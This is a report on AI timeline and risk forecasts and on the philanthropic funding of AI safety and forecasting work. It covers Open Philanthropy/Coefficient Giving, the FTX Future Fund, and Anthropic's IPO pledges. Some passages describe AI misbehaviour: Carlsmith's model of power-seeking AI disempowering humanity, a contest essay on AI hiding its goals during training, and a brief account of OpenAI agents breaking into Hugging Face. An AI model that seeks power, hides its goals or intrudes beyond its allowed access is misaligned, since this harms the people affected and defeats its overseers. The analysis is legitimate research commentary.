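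Tom Davidson wrote reports on the first three hypotheses. His method for "soon" uses very little information about AI. It starts with a guess at how often ambitious research fields succeed and lowers the guess for every year of failure. If AI research had a 1 in 300 chance of reaching its goal in its first year, 1956, then after 64 years without success, the chance for the next year is about 1 in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also considered versions that count the growing number of researchers and growing computing power. His central estimate for 2036 was 8%. Beckstead later drew on this figure when he set out his own timeline.

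For "fast", Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. For "big", he considered economic growth, which has averaged about 2% a year in rich economies since 1900. According to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, he found it plausible that AI could make growth ten times faster by 2100. The team's best-known reports are Ajeya Cotra's on "soon" and Joe Carlsmith's on "bad".

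### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong in September 2020. She asked readers not to share its graphics widely, partly because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The central idea of the draft, which ran to more than 200 pages, is that transformative AI becomes possible once somebody can afford enough computation to train it. One can therefore forecast the date by estimating how much computation that takes and when it will be affordable.

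Cotra began with the amount needed, counted in single arithmetic operations. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used biology for comparison, which is why she called her comparisons "biological anchors". Three of them assume a neural network whose size she based on the human brain. They differ in the "horizon", meaning how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. Longer horizons make each lesson more expensive. These are her weights and her middle estimates, which people were still disputing five years later in a LessWrong discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*:

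| Anchor | Comparison | Weight | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to adulthood, adjusted upwards because machines learn less efficiently | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
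| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The last column reflects better training methods. Researchers had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress and a limit to the total gain.

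She then estimated what developers could afford. She assumed the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected somebody to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and maximum spending per run to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy.

By her middle values, a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and would buy 64 times as many in 2035. A developer would by then spend up to $32 billion, enough for about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Better methods would have cut the short-horizon requirement from 10³¹ operations to about 3 × 10²⁹. The developer could therefore nearly afford the training run in 2035, and could afford it in 2036. But if the medium-horizon anchor is right, the run would still cost about 800 times too much.

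Cotra made this comparison for every year, allowing for a wide range of requirements around each middle value, and took a weighted average of the results. Her probability passed 50% in about 2050. In August 2022 she moved this median to about 2040. By then she thought an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that developers might be able to train one with fairly quick feedback.

Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. He told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were clearly false. He argued that a brain and a computer work by different mechanisms, so the amount that one computes need not be evidence about the other. A defender of the report answered in the *Contradict my take* thread that comparisons between natural and artificial designs had roughly worked in a few cases where people knew the answer. The defender admitted that the written support for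 this, an eight-page document, was thin, and called biological anchors a bad way to predict timelines but better than all the others.

Kokotajlo liked the framework but replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate. He recalls getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably starting from a hunch and choosing inputs to match. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but said that working with this model had changed his. The 20-year gap suggests that the forecast depended mostly on the inputs. Two people could still use the model to find exactly which inputs they disagreed about.

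Some of those inputs were debatable in 2020. If the short-horizon requirement kept halving every 16 months without limit, the training run in the example would become affordable about four years earlier. Cotra's model also left out the help AI would give AI research before it became transformative. Davidson built on her framework and included that help in the model behind his *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

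The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in 2022 and returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and seeing that larger training runs would drive it. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is about systems that do powerful kinds of work, such as science or hacking, better than the best people. They also make plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

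| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
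| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was a risk of about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

The product changes quickly when several inputs change together. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% gives 11.6%, while lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%. The first total is nine times the second, though neither 60% nor 20% is an extreme estimate for a single premise. Eli Lifland, whose six steps resemble Carlsmith's, arrived at about 35%.

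Yudkowsky (2025), whose post opened the *Contradict my take* thread, called Carlsmith's calculation a blatant "Multiple Stage Fallacy". He argued that anybody can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. People hesitate to give any step a probability of 95% or more, and ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. They may also forget to assume, when estimating a later step, that the earlier ones have already happened. For example, if AI systems have just caused a trillion dollars of damage, developers evidently can't control them very well, which makes humanity's complete loss of power more likely than it seems today. A catastrophe might also happen without one of the steps.

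Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the earlier steps and every route to catastrophe passes through every step. Defenders of the method can reply that forecasters should choose general steps and think harder about each condition. Assuming the earlier steps have happened can also lower a later probability, since a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into shutting the systems down. One way to check an estimate is to combine several steps into one. Carlsmith's last five premises multiply to about 8%, so a reader can ask directly whether 8% is a sensible estimate of the risk once such systems are feasible. A reader who would say 40% disagrees with at least one of the five probabilities or has in mind a danger the list leaves out.

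### Paying outsiders to disagree

The FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker that Beckstead led, offered large prizes to people who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead announced the competition in September 2022 and gave his own probabilities for entrants to challenge. He called them fair betting odds and said they did not come from a detailed published model.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to |
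|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

Anyone who moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75% would get $1.5 million. The best reference work or critique on a question would get $200,000, and smaller prizes started at $15,000. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters could recommend extra awards.

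Beckstead thought Carlsmith's estimates were reasonable but perhaps somewhat low overall. The 8% from Carlsmith's last five premises is close to the 7% at which the fund would have paid, though Beckstead and Carlsmith defined the AI in question differently.

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt before the deadline. Beckstead resigned with the rest of the team and added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy said it would run its own contest, partly so that people who had started work would still publish it.

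Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for essays on two similar questions. The judges were employees who stayed anonymous so that nobody could tailor an essay to one person's beliefs. Their estimates already varied widely, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. They gave two-thirds of the mark for considerations that changed their beliefs and the rest for clarifying the concepts.

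The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, names six winners:

| Prize | Winners | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its makers' control |
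| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that hides its real goals during training is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of AI catastrophe from comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about the inputs affects estimates of AI risk |

Halperin and his colleagues used interest rates as evidence. People who expect to be either much richer or dead within 30 years have little reason to save. Long-term interest rates would be high if many investors thought that way, but they were not.

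Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money went to arguments for later AI or lower risk, and the winning titles mostly fit his description. The contest also attracted pessimists, and the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page lists an entry called *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*. But judges who already took AI risk seriously may have found sceptical arguments newer to them. Nobody can tell whether they favoured reassuring conclusions without comparing the winners with the other 129 entries. Schukraft wrote that the judges didn't endorse every argument and that another panel could reasonably have picked other winners. His announcement doesn't report any change in the judges'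 probabilities or the budget.

### Did the estimates drive the grants?

Karnofsky's 2016 post contains the clearest link between a forecast and a funding decision. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area even without his 10% estimate, but a lower priority. His statement doesn't show how much money depended on the estimate.

Yudkowsky believes that in later years, until ChatGPT appeared, a median estimate of 30 years or more to advanced AI and a risk estimate below 10% were "in effective control" of Open Philanthropy's money. He recalls its staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly the views of Cotra and Carlsmith.

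Several people with inside knowledge answered him in the thread. One agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% risk fairly summarised the organisation's views in 2020, but thought these figures had little effect on its technical research grants. Funders would rather prepare for early and dangerous AI, much as Karnofsky had argued in 2016, because they have more influence in those scenarios.

Another commenter, evidently Karnofsky, had overseen the AI work from 2016 to 2022. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed plenty to justify urgent action, and that he had spent a lot of time considering what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. Some people with shorter timelines, he added, had wanted him to work less on policy and give out money more freely, but he still thinks that would have been worse.

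Yudkowsky was not satisfied. He thinks a funder who expects AI to be far off and fairly safe, but pays for research just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He also suspects that researchers tell a funder what it wants to hear. A former grantee recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee once refused to share an opinion for this reason. Concern about reputation may also have influenced grants. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy's account of a grant to MIRI said that it considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal it would send.

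All this testimony comes from people with reputations at stake and was given years later. It supports Karnofsky's account that the possibility of advanced AI arriving early influenced the plans, which his 2016 post confirms. It can't show whether shorter timelines would have led to a larger budget. To work that out, the funder would need to estimate how much good extra spending does at different dates and levels of risk. Cotra was working on part of this in early 2021, when she said in her *AMA* on the EA Forum that she was trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. To be worth making, a grant must remove at least that much risk per dollar.

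The Future Fund's prize rules show roughly how much its plans depended on its AI estimates. Beckstead said better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, but he set the prize thresholds at the points where a new estimate would significantly change the fund's thinking. If its risk estimate had risen from 15% to 20%, its plans would probably have stayed much the same.

### How the forecasts have changed

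| Person and question | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, transformative AI | 50% by 2060 (2021) | More than 50% by about 2031 (2025) |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 50% by about 2050 (2020) | 50% by about 2040 (2022) |
| Carlsmith, catastrophe by 2070 | About 5% (2021) | More than 10% (2022) |

Karnofsky's later figure comes from the comment that is evidently his. All three people revised their estimates towards earlier or more dangerous AI. Forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so several revisions in the same direction can suggest that the original estimates were biased. The evidence for bias is weak here because the three worked together and saw the same surprising progress.

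Forecasts with earlier dates were available at the time. Toby Ord wrote in reply to Yudkowsky that in 2017 he had asked well-known staff of Bostrom's institute to draw their probabilities for AGI over time. The eight medians he reported ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those was 2034. Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though he said then that the bet wasn't very serious. A commenter who compared him with Cotra judged that she would prove closer if AI capable of killing everyone arrived after 2037, and gave a 55% chance that such AI would arrive by then.

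It is also too early to say that Cotra was wrong. As Matthew Barnett pointed out in the same discussion, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Barnett's median estimate for when such software will arrive is around 2045. But AI could become dangerous well before it can speed up growth that much, so a funder of safety research might need to plan for an earlier date than the one Cotra was estimating.

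## Grant records: the money for work on AI risk

After Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, Open Philanthropy quickly became the main source of grants for work on AI risk. By 2023 it had given the field $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff's scholarly chapter on these donors, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Much more may come from the seven founders of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. They have promised to give away shares worth about $112 billion at the price investors paid when the company went public in November 2026, but they have not promised the money to AI risk in particular.

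### The first donors

Until 2015 the field depended on a small group of private donors. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI, but in 2005 the institute began to work on the dangers instead. The investor Peter Thiel was its lead donor, and Jaan Tallinn also supported it. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building AGI, and Thiel became its first investor. Thiel was therefore funding AI safety and investing in AI more than ten years before Anthropic's listing.

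In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which ran the Puerto Rico conference that had impressed Karnofsky. Musk also helped launch OpenAI, then a nonprofit, together with Thiel, Sam Altman and others. Campos and Schiff write that these backers donated $1 billion, but that was the amount they announced, not necessarily the amount OpenAI received.

Open Philanthropy's best-known early grant was $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. People in the field still argue about the grant, which was about 9% of what Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk by 2023. Critics say the money contributed to OpenAI's success and so made AI progress faster and more dangerous. Defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from somebody else, or a little earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. They disagree about what would have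 happened without the grant, which grant records can't show.

The rest of the money went to many kinds of work. As Campos and Schiff describe, Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and training for young researchers. It supported MIRI and Bostrom's institute and helped new organisations start. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it rapidly increased its grants for policy work.

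In 2022 the FTX Future Fund looked likely to become a second large funder, but FTX went bankrupt that November. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of EA's main financial backers, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The collapse presumably left work on AI risk even more dependent on Open Philanthropy. A full total for the field would include the Future Fund's grants and Tallinn's gifts as well as Open Philanthropy's $330 million.

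### How much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to AI

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It had mostly advised one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and now wanted to serve many donors. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started...* reports that the organisation will advise major donors without charge. It also turned its causes into separate funds, so a donor can support one without the others. The old name had also led journalists to mistake the organisation for part of OpenAI.

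Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, more than 50% above its 2024 total. If the 2025 total was only just over $1 billion, Coefficient directed a little under $700 million in 2024. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, wrote in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Coefficient has given more to global health than to any other cause.

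Published totals for Coefficient's giving over its whole history do not agree. In November 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Coefficient had directed more than $4 billion of Moskovitz and Tuna's money. A year later, in an article that KSL carried, AP put the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion. Giving of about $2 billion a year can't explain that increase, so the two figures probably count different things. The larger one may include money from other donors, or grants that Coefficient has promised but will pay over several years. In July 2026, for example, it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

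This makes the share that goes to AI hard to calculate, but AI risk seems to have received around a tenth of the money in the years up to 2023. Coefficient gave about $3.7 billion from 2024 to 2026. Subtracting that from $8 billion leaves about $4.3 billion, and the $330 million for AI risk is 8% of that. Using the $4 billion figure instead, and subtracting what Coefficient gave in 2024 and most of 2025, leaves about $2.4 billion and a share of 14%.

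The share since then is less clear, because the yearly totals combine all causes. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. That grant is more than a tenth of what the whole field had received from Open Philanthropy by 2023, which suggests that AI grants have grown a lot, but it is only about 3% of what Coefficient directed in 2025. To find the AI share for 2024, 2025 or 2026, someone would have to decide which grants count and add them up.

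Coefficient used to have a single programme for training people and building communities around global catastrophic risks. After changing its name, it split this work between a fund for AI and a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The general fund pays for parts of the EA community, which supplies many of the people who work on AI risk. Two researchers could therefore agree on the size of every grant and still calculate different shares for AI if one counts that community work and the other doesn't.

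Grant lists also leave out the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves. Anthropic does its safety research in-house, where it has commercial value as well as public benefits. Since ChatGPT's release, companies have been able to offer wages and computing power that nonprofits can't match. Company spending on safety may well exceed the total of all grants, but outsiders would struggle to separate it from the cost of making a product that customers trust.

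### How Coefficient chooses a grant

When Tuna began giving money away, people often advised her to follow her passions. She understood why, but she thought that if all large donors did so, they would miss some of the best opportunities to help. She and Moskovitz therefore worked with GiveWell to build a research team that compares causes before looking for grants.

Within a cause, the staff try to estimate what a grant would change. If a researcher asks for money to study a question that ten other teams are already studying, the grant may achieve little even if her results are excellent, because another team would probably have found the same thing. A less talented researcher with a question nobody else is studying could be the better choice. Campos and Schiff call this reasoning central to EA and point out that it makes grants harder to judge. The funder has to estimate both what the grantee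 will do and what everyone else would do without her.

The results of AI safety work are harder to measure than those of most charities. A conservation charity can count animals or test river water, but nobody can observe how much a research paper has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Funders rely on indirect signs, and which signs they trust depends on how they expect AI to develop. Someone who thinks AI companies will have to solve the problem themselves may welcome a grant that helps them, while someone who wants the companies to stop may consider it harmful. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation with a central role in the field, closed one of its main programmes because it was seriously unsure whether the programme had done good or harm.

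In the early years, no university offered a degree in AI safety, so funders often had to fund people without the usual academic record.

Redwood shows what such a grant can achieve. Coefficient had helped it get started, and the $36 million followed in November 2025. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because few customers would have paid for such a team before anything had gone wrong, and governments that set up their own AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

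Coefficient made the grant eight months before the breach, so it cannot have had this investigation in mind. The grant paid for a team with rare skills that OpenAI later needed. This is good evidence that Redwood was useful in 2026, but much weaker evidence that the grant made a catastrophe less likely, which is Coefficient's reason for funding AI safety.

### Why so few donors pay for the field

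Berger thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but can't win over a majority of voters or find paying customers. AI risk fitted that description well in 2016. Nobody could sell protection from a catastrophe that might never come, and most donors found the subject strange. Donors who follow their own interests are unlikely to choose it, and those who want to see results have few to look at. The remaining donors were mainly people willing to act on an argument about small probabilities and very large stakes.

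Moskovitz and Tuna probably supply well over four-fifths of what Coefficient spends on AI. Donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures, gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, about a fifth of the total. The Independent reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health.

A new donor to AI safety also needs someone who can tell promising projects from useless ones, and Coefficient has one of the few experienced teams. In an article published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna says she always meant for other donors to use its research. If they do, the field will have more sources of money, but the same few people will still heavily influence where it goes.

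### What Anthropic's listing may add

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They sold for $83 each in the offering and closed at $97.17 that day, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar awards, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

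Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. AP values the pledge at $112 billion, while a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their whole stake at nearly $150 billion, which would make the pledge worth almost $120 billion. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion. By November the same pledge was worth three times as much because the share price had risen. Each $1 rise in the share price now adds about $1.3 billion to its value. The founders sold over 23 million shares in the offering, for about $1.9 billion, so nearly all of the pledge is still in shares.

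On 18 October, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The company says the fund could give to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly, or help workers who lose out because of AI. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that, at the announcement, Anthropic had not explained who would run the fund or when it would start paying.

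The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, not a charitable foundation. A foundation in the United States has to give away 5% of its assets each year. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said that the fund would not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could even take the money back.

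Employees have also made pledges, and Anthropic matches their donations. It contributes three shares for every share donated by staff who joined early, and one for every share donated by newer staff. If an early employee donates $1 million in shares, charity therefore receives $4 million in total. About half the staff take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate of the sums involved by the news site TechCrunch.

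| Money | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2023 | $330 million | AI risk | Granted |
| Coefficient's grant to Redwood, 2025 | $36 million | AI safety research | Granted |
| Coefficient's giving in 2024 | A little under $700 million | All causes | Granted (worked out from 2025) |
| Coefficient's giving in 2025 | Over $1 billion | All causes | Granted |
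| Coefficient's giving in 2026 | $2 billion | All causes | Forecast from September |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Charity in general | Pledge |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at about $95 a share | Public benefit, as Anthropic decides | Shares under Anthropic's control |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Charities the employees choose | Pledge (estimate) |
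| Anthropic's matching shares | About $53 billion | The same charities | Depends on employees' gifts |
| New donors from AI companies | About $40 billion a year | All causes | Projection |

Only the $330 million and the $36 million are entirely for work on AI risk. The Anthropic figures are based on different share prices, and some may overlap if the founders also use the matching scheme, so adding them up would give a misleading total.

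Most of this money will not reach charities soon. Many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Some will give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money set aside for charity. Donors usually get a tax deduction when they put money in, but it can stay there for years before they choose the recipients.

How much of the money will go to AI risk is also uncertain. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to AI safety and to organisations with links to EA. Transformer found many ties between EA and Anthropic's staff, nearly 30 of whom registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. But GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is also preparing for larger donations, and Singer hopes the new donors will make a real difference to extreme poverty. At least one founder plans to give to a government savings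 programme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary.

Berger rounded the $40 billion a year from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, it would come to $37 billion. Berger compared this to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American giving.

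The 10% giving rate is the weakest part of the estimate. If the new donors gave away only the 5% that the law requires of foundations, the total would be $18.5 billion, and many of them will use arrangements with no minimum. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by Geneva Global, a consultancy that advises donors, predicts that they will stay close to the minimum. The historian Benjamin Soskis told AP that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes, although he thinks fear and hope about AI may make this group give more urgently. OpenAI also has not gone public yet, and may not do so before 2027.

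Even on cautious assumptions, the new donors would give work on AI risk about $1.9 billion a year, more than five times what Open Philanthropy gave it in total up to 2023. This assumes they would spend 5% a year and give a tenth of that to AI risk, roughly the share Open Philanthropy seems to have given it.

### Scrutiny paid for with AI shares

If this money arrives, the funding of many people who check AI companies will depend on the price of AI shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) calls independent scrutiny a "derivative" of the companies' valuations, borrowing the term for a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. If a researcher with a grant from Anthropic's founders publishes a serious fault she has found in Claude, the company's share price may fall, and her funders will have less to give. This can affect what she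 decides to study even if nobody threatens her.

Coefficient's ties to Anthropic create another conflict of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. When Redwood investigates OpenAI with Coefficient's money, a harsh report could look like a favour to OpenAI's main competitor. These ties don't show that Redwood's analysis was biased, and OpenAI itself chose to bring Redwood in. Journalists funded by Coefficient face the same problem. Transformer disclosed in its detailed article on the pledges that Coefficient is its main funder.

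A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it themselves. This answers the charge that they fund AI safety to get richer, but it doesn't separate the grants from Anthropic's share price, because the nonprofit has more to spend when the shares rise. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls the shares or what the money will support.

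Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the companies' rivalry than others do. His strongest evidence so far is that most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. That evidence will weaken if many of Anthropic's staff give through Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation, the other big prospective funder, has a more direct conflict of interest because it owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board.

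Berger also argues that governments move too slowly to build this expertise and that companies should not regulate themselves. These are good reasons to accept charitable money when the alternative is no outside scrutiny, but they do not make the scrutiny independent.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told AP that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having more donors gives charities less protection than it seems to if those donors are Anthropic employees with the same shares, because a fall in the share price would make them all poorer at once. An ordinary market fall would not be morally comparable to the fraud that caused FTX's collapse, but a charity that had hired staff because of the pledges would still run short of money.

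Donors could weaken the link by selling their shares early and paying for several years of work at once. A researcher whose salary is already funded can criticise Anthropic without worrying about its share price, though she may still worry about whether the donor will renew the grant. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell most of their shares until spring.

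## Grant records: the money for forecasting, and whether it was well spent

In 2025, Open Philanthropy said it had given more than $44 million to forecasting, in 31 grants. It had spent several times as much on AI risk, but few other donors gave large sums to forecasting. The organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though some grants continue through its other funds. People in the field still disagree about what the money achieved, partly because most of the decisions that forecasts are supposed to have improved are secret.

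### From a sideline to a fund

Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015, long before it treated forecasting as a separate cause. In March 2016, it gave the University of Pennsylvania $500,000 for Tetlock's research and filed the grant under "Other areas". Its AI governance team, led by Luke Muehlhauser, who had directed the Singularity Institute, later handled the forecasting grants.

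Benjamin Tereick, an economist who had studied long-term forecasts at Oxford, took over the programme in August 2023. Tereick (2024) announced that forecasting was an official focus area with two full-time staff, himself and Javier Prieto. They wanted to persuade people who make important decisions to use forecasts, and they wanted to fund forecasts that could change those decisions. Tereick wrote that he did not yet know which kind of project was most promising and would probably try several. The two also ran forecasting inside Open Philanthropy, where staff often predict, when they approve a grant, what it will achieve.

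The announcement drew criticism at once. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who put the risk from misaligned AI at about 35%, commented that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants seemed much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He found the public results of the platforms it had funded underwhelming for the money, though he said they might have had some influence in private. He had also been "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus and then Manifold, and thought he had spent too much time on them. Another commenter replied to the sceptics that forecasts of AI timelines had probably redirected more charitable money in recent years than any other research.

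The fund's last big plan was to pay for AI systems that make forecasts or help people use them. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the team expected that AI would soon match or beat the top superforecasters and make forecasts much cheaper. The team planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on proposals that arrived by 6 February 2026. On 25 February, it told applicants that the fund was winding down and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

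Coefficient gave no reason in this update or in its later notice of the closure, so outsiders can't tell whether it had concluded that forecasting did too little good or just wanted fewer separate funds.

The loss of funding affected small groups. QURI, which developed Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs, has stopped active development. In a discussion under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, someone from the group recalls that the FTX Future Fund and then Coefficient's Forecasting Fund took an interest in this kind of work, but "both closed fairly quickly". Most EA funders now focus on other areas, such as technical AI safety.

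### Who received the money

The table lists the main forecasting grants and contracts whose amounts are public. The last column shows which cause Open Philanthropy filed each one under.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Filed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | General support for three years, 2025 | $10,080,000 | Forecasting |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Research and a new platform, three years from 2022 | $6,305,675 | Forecasting |
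| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, two years | $1,071,000 | AI risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Four smaller awards | $385,000 | Mostly forecasting |
| Metaculus | Three grants to develop its platform | $11,250,000 | Forecasting |
| Metaculus | Two AI tournament projects | $632,400 | One under each |
| Mantic | Better AI forecasters, for use in AI governance | $610,000 | Forecasting |
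| Sage | Software for practising and recording forecasts | $550,000 | Forecasting |
| University of Pennsylvania | Tetlock's research, 2016 | $500,000 | Other areas |
| Good Judgment Inc. | Forecasts on Covid, bird flu and AI | $456,500 | Forecasting |
| FutureSearch | Automatic writing of forecasting questions | $356,000 | Forecasting |
| Swift Centre | Workshops for British policymakers | $200,000 | Forecasting |
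| Hypermind | AI tournament with Metaculus | $121,124 | AI risk |
| Swift Centre | Forecasts on alternatives to meat | $116,707 | Farm animal welfare |
| **All grants filed under forecasting by 2025** | | **Over $44 million** | |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, received about $17.8 million in total. Its largest award paid for estimates of existential risks, research on how to forecast them, and a search for early warning signs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* says, in the funder's words, that the earlier grant was meant to improve public policy as well as reduce existential risk.

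Open Philanthropy's grants database lists another $11.9 million for Metaculus. These two organisations received nearly two-thirds of the money filed under forecasting.

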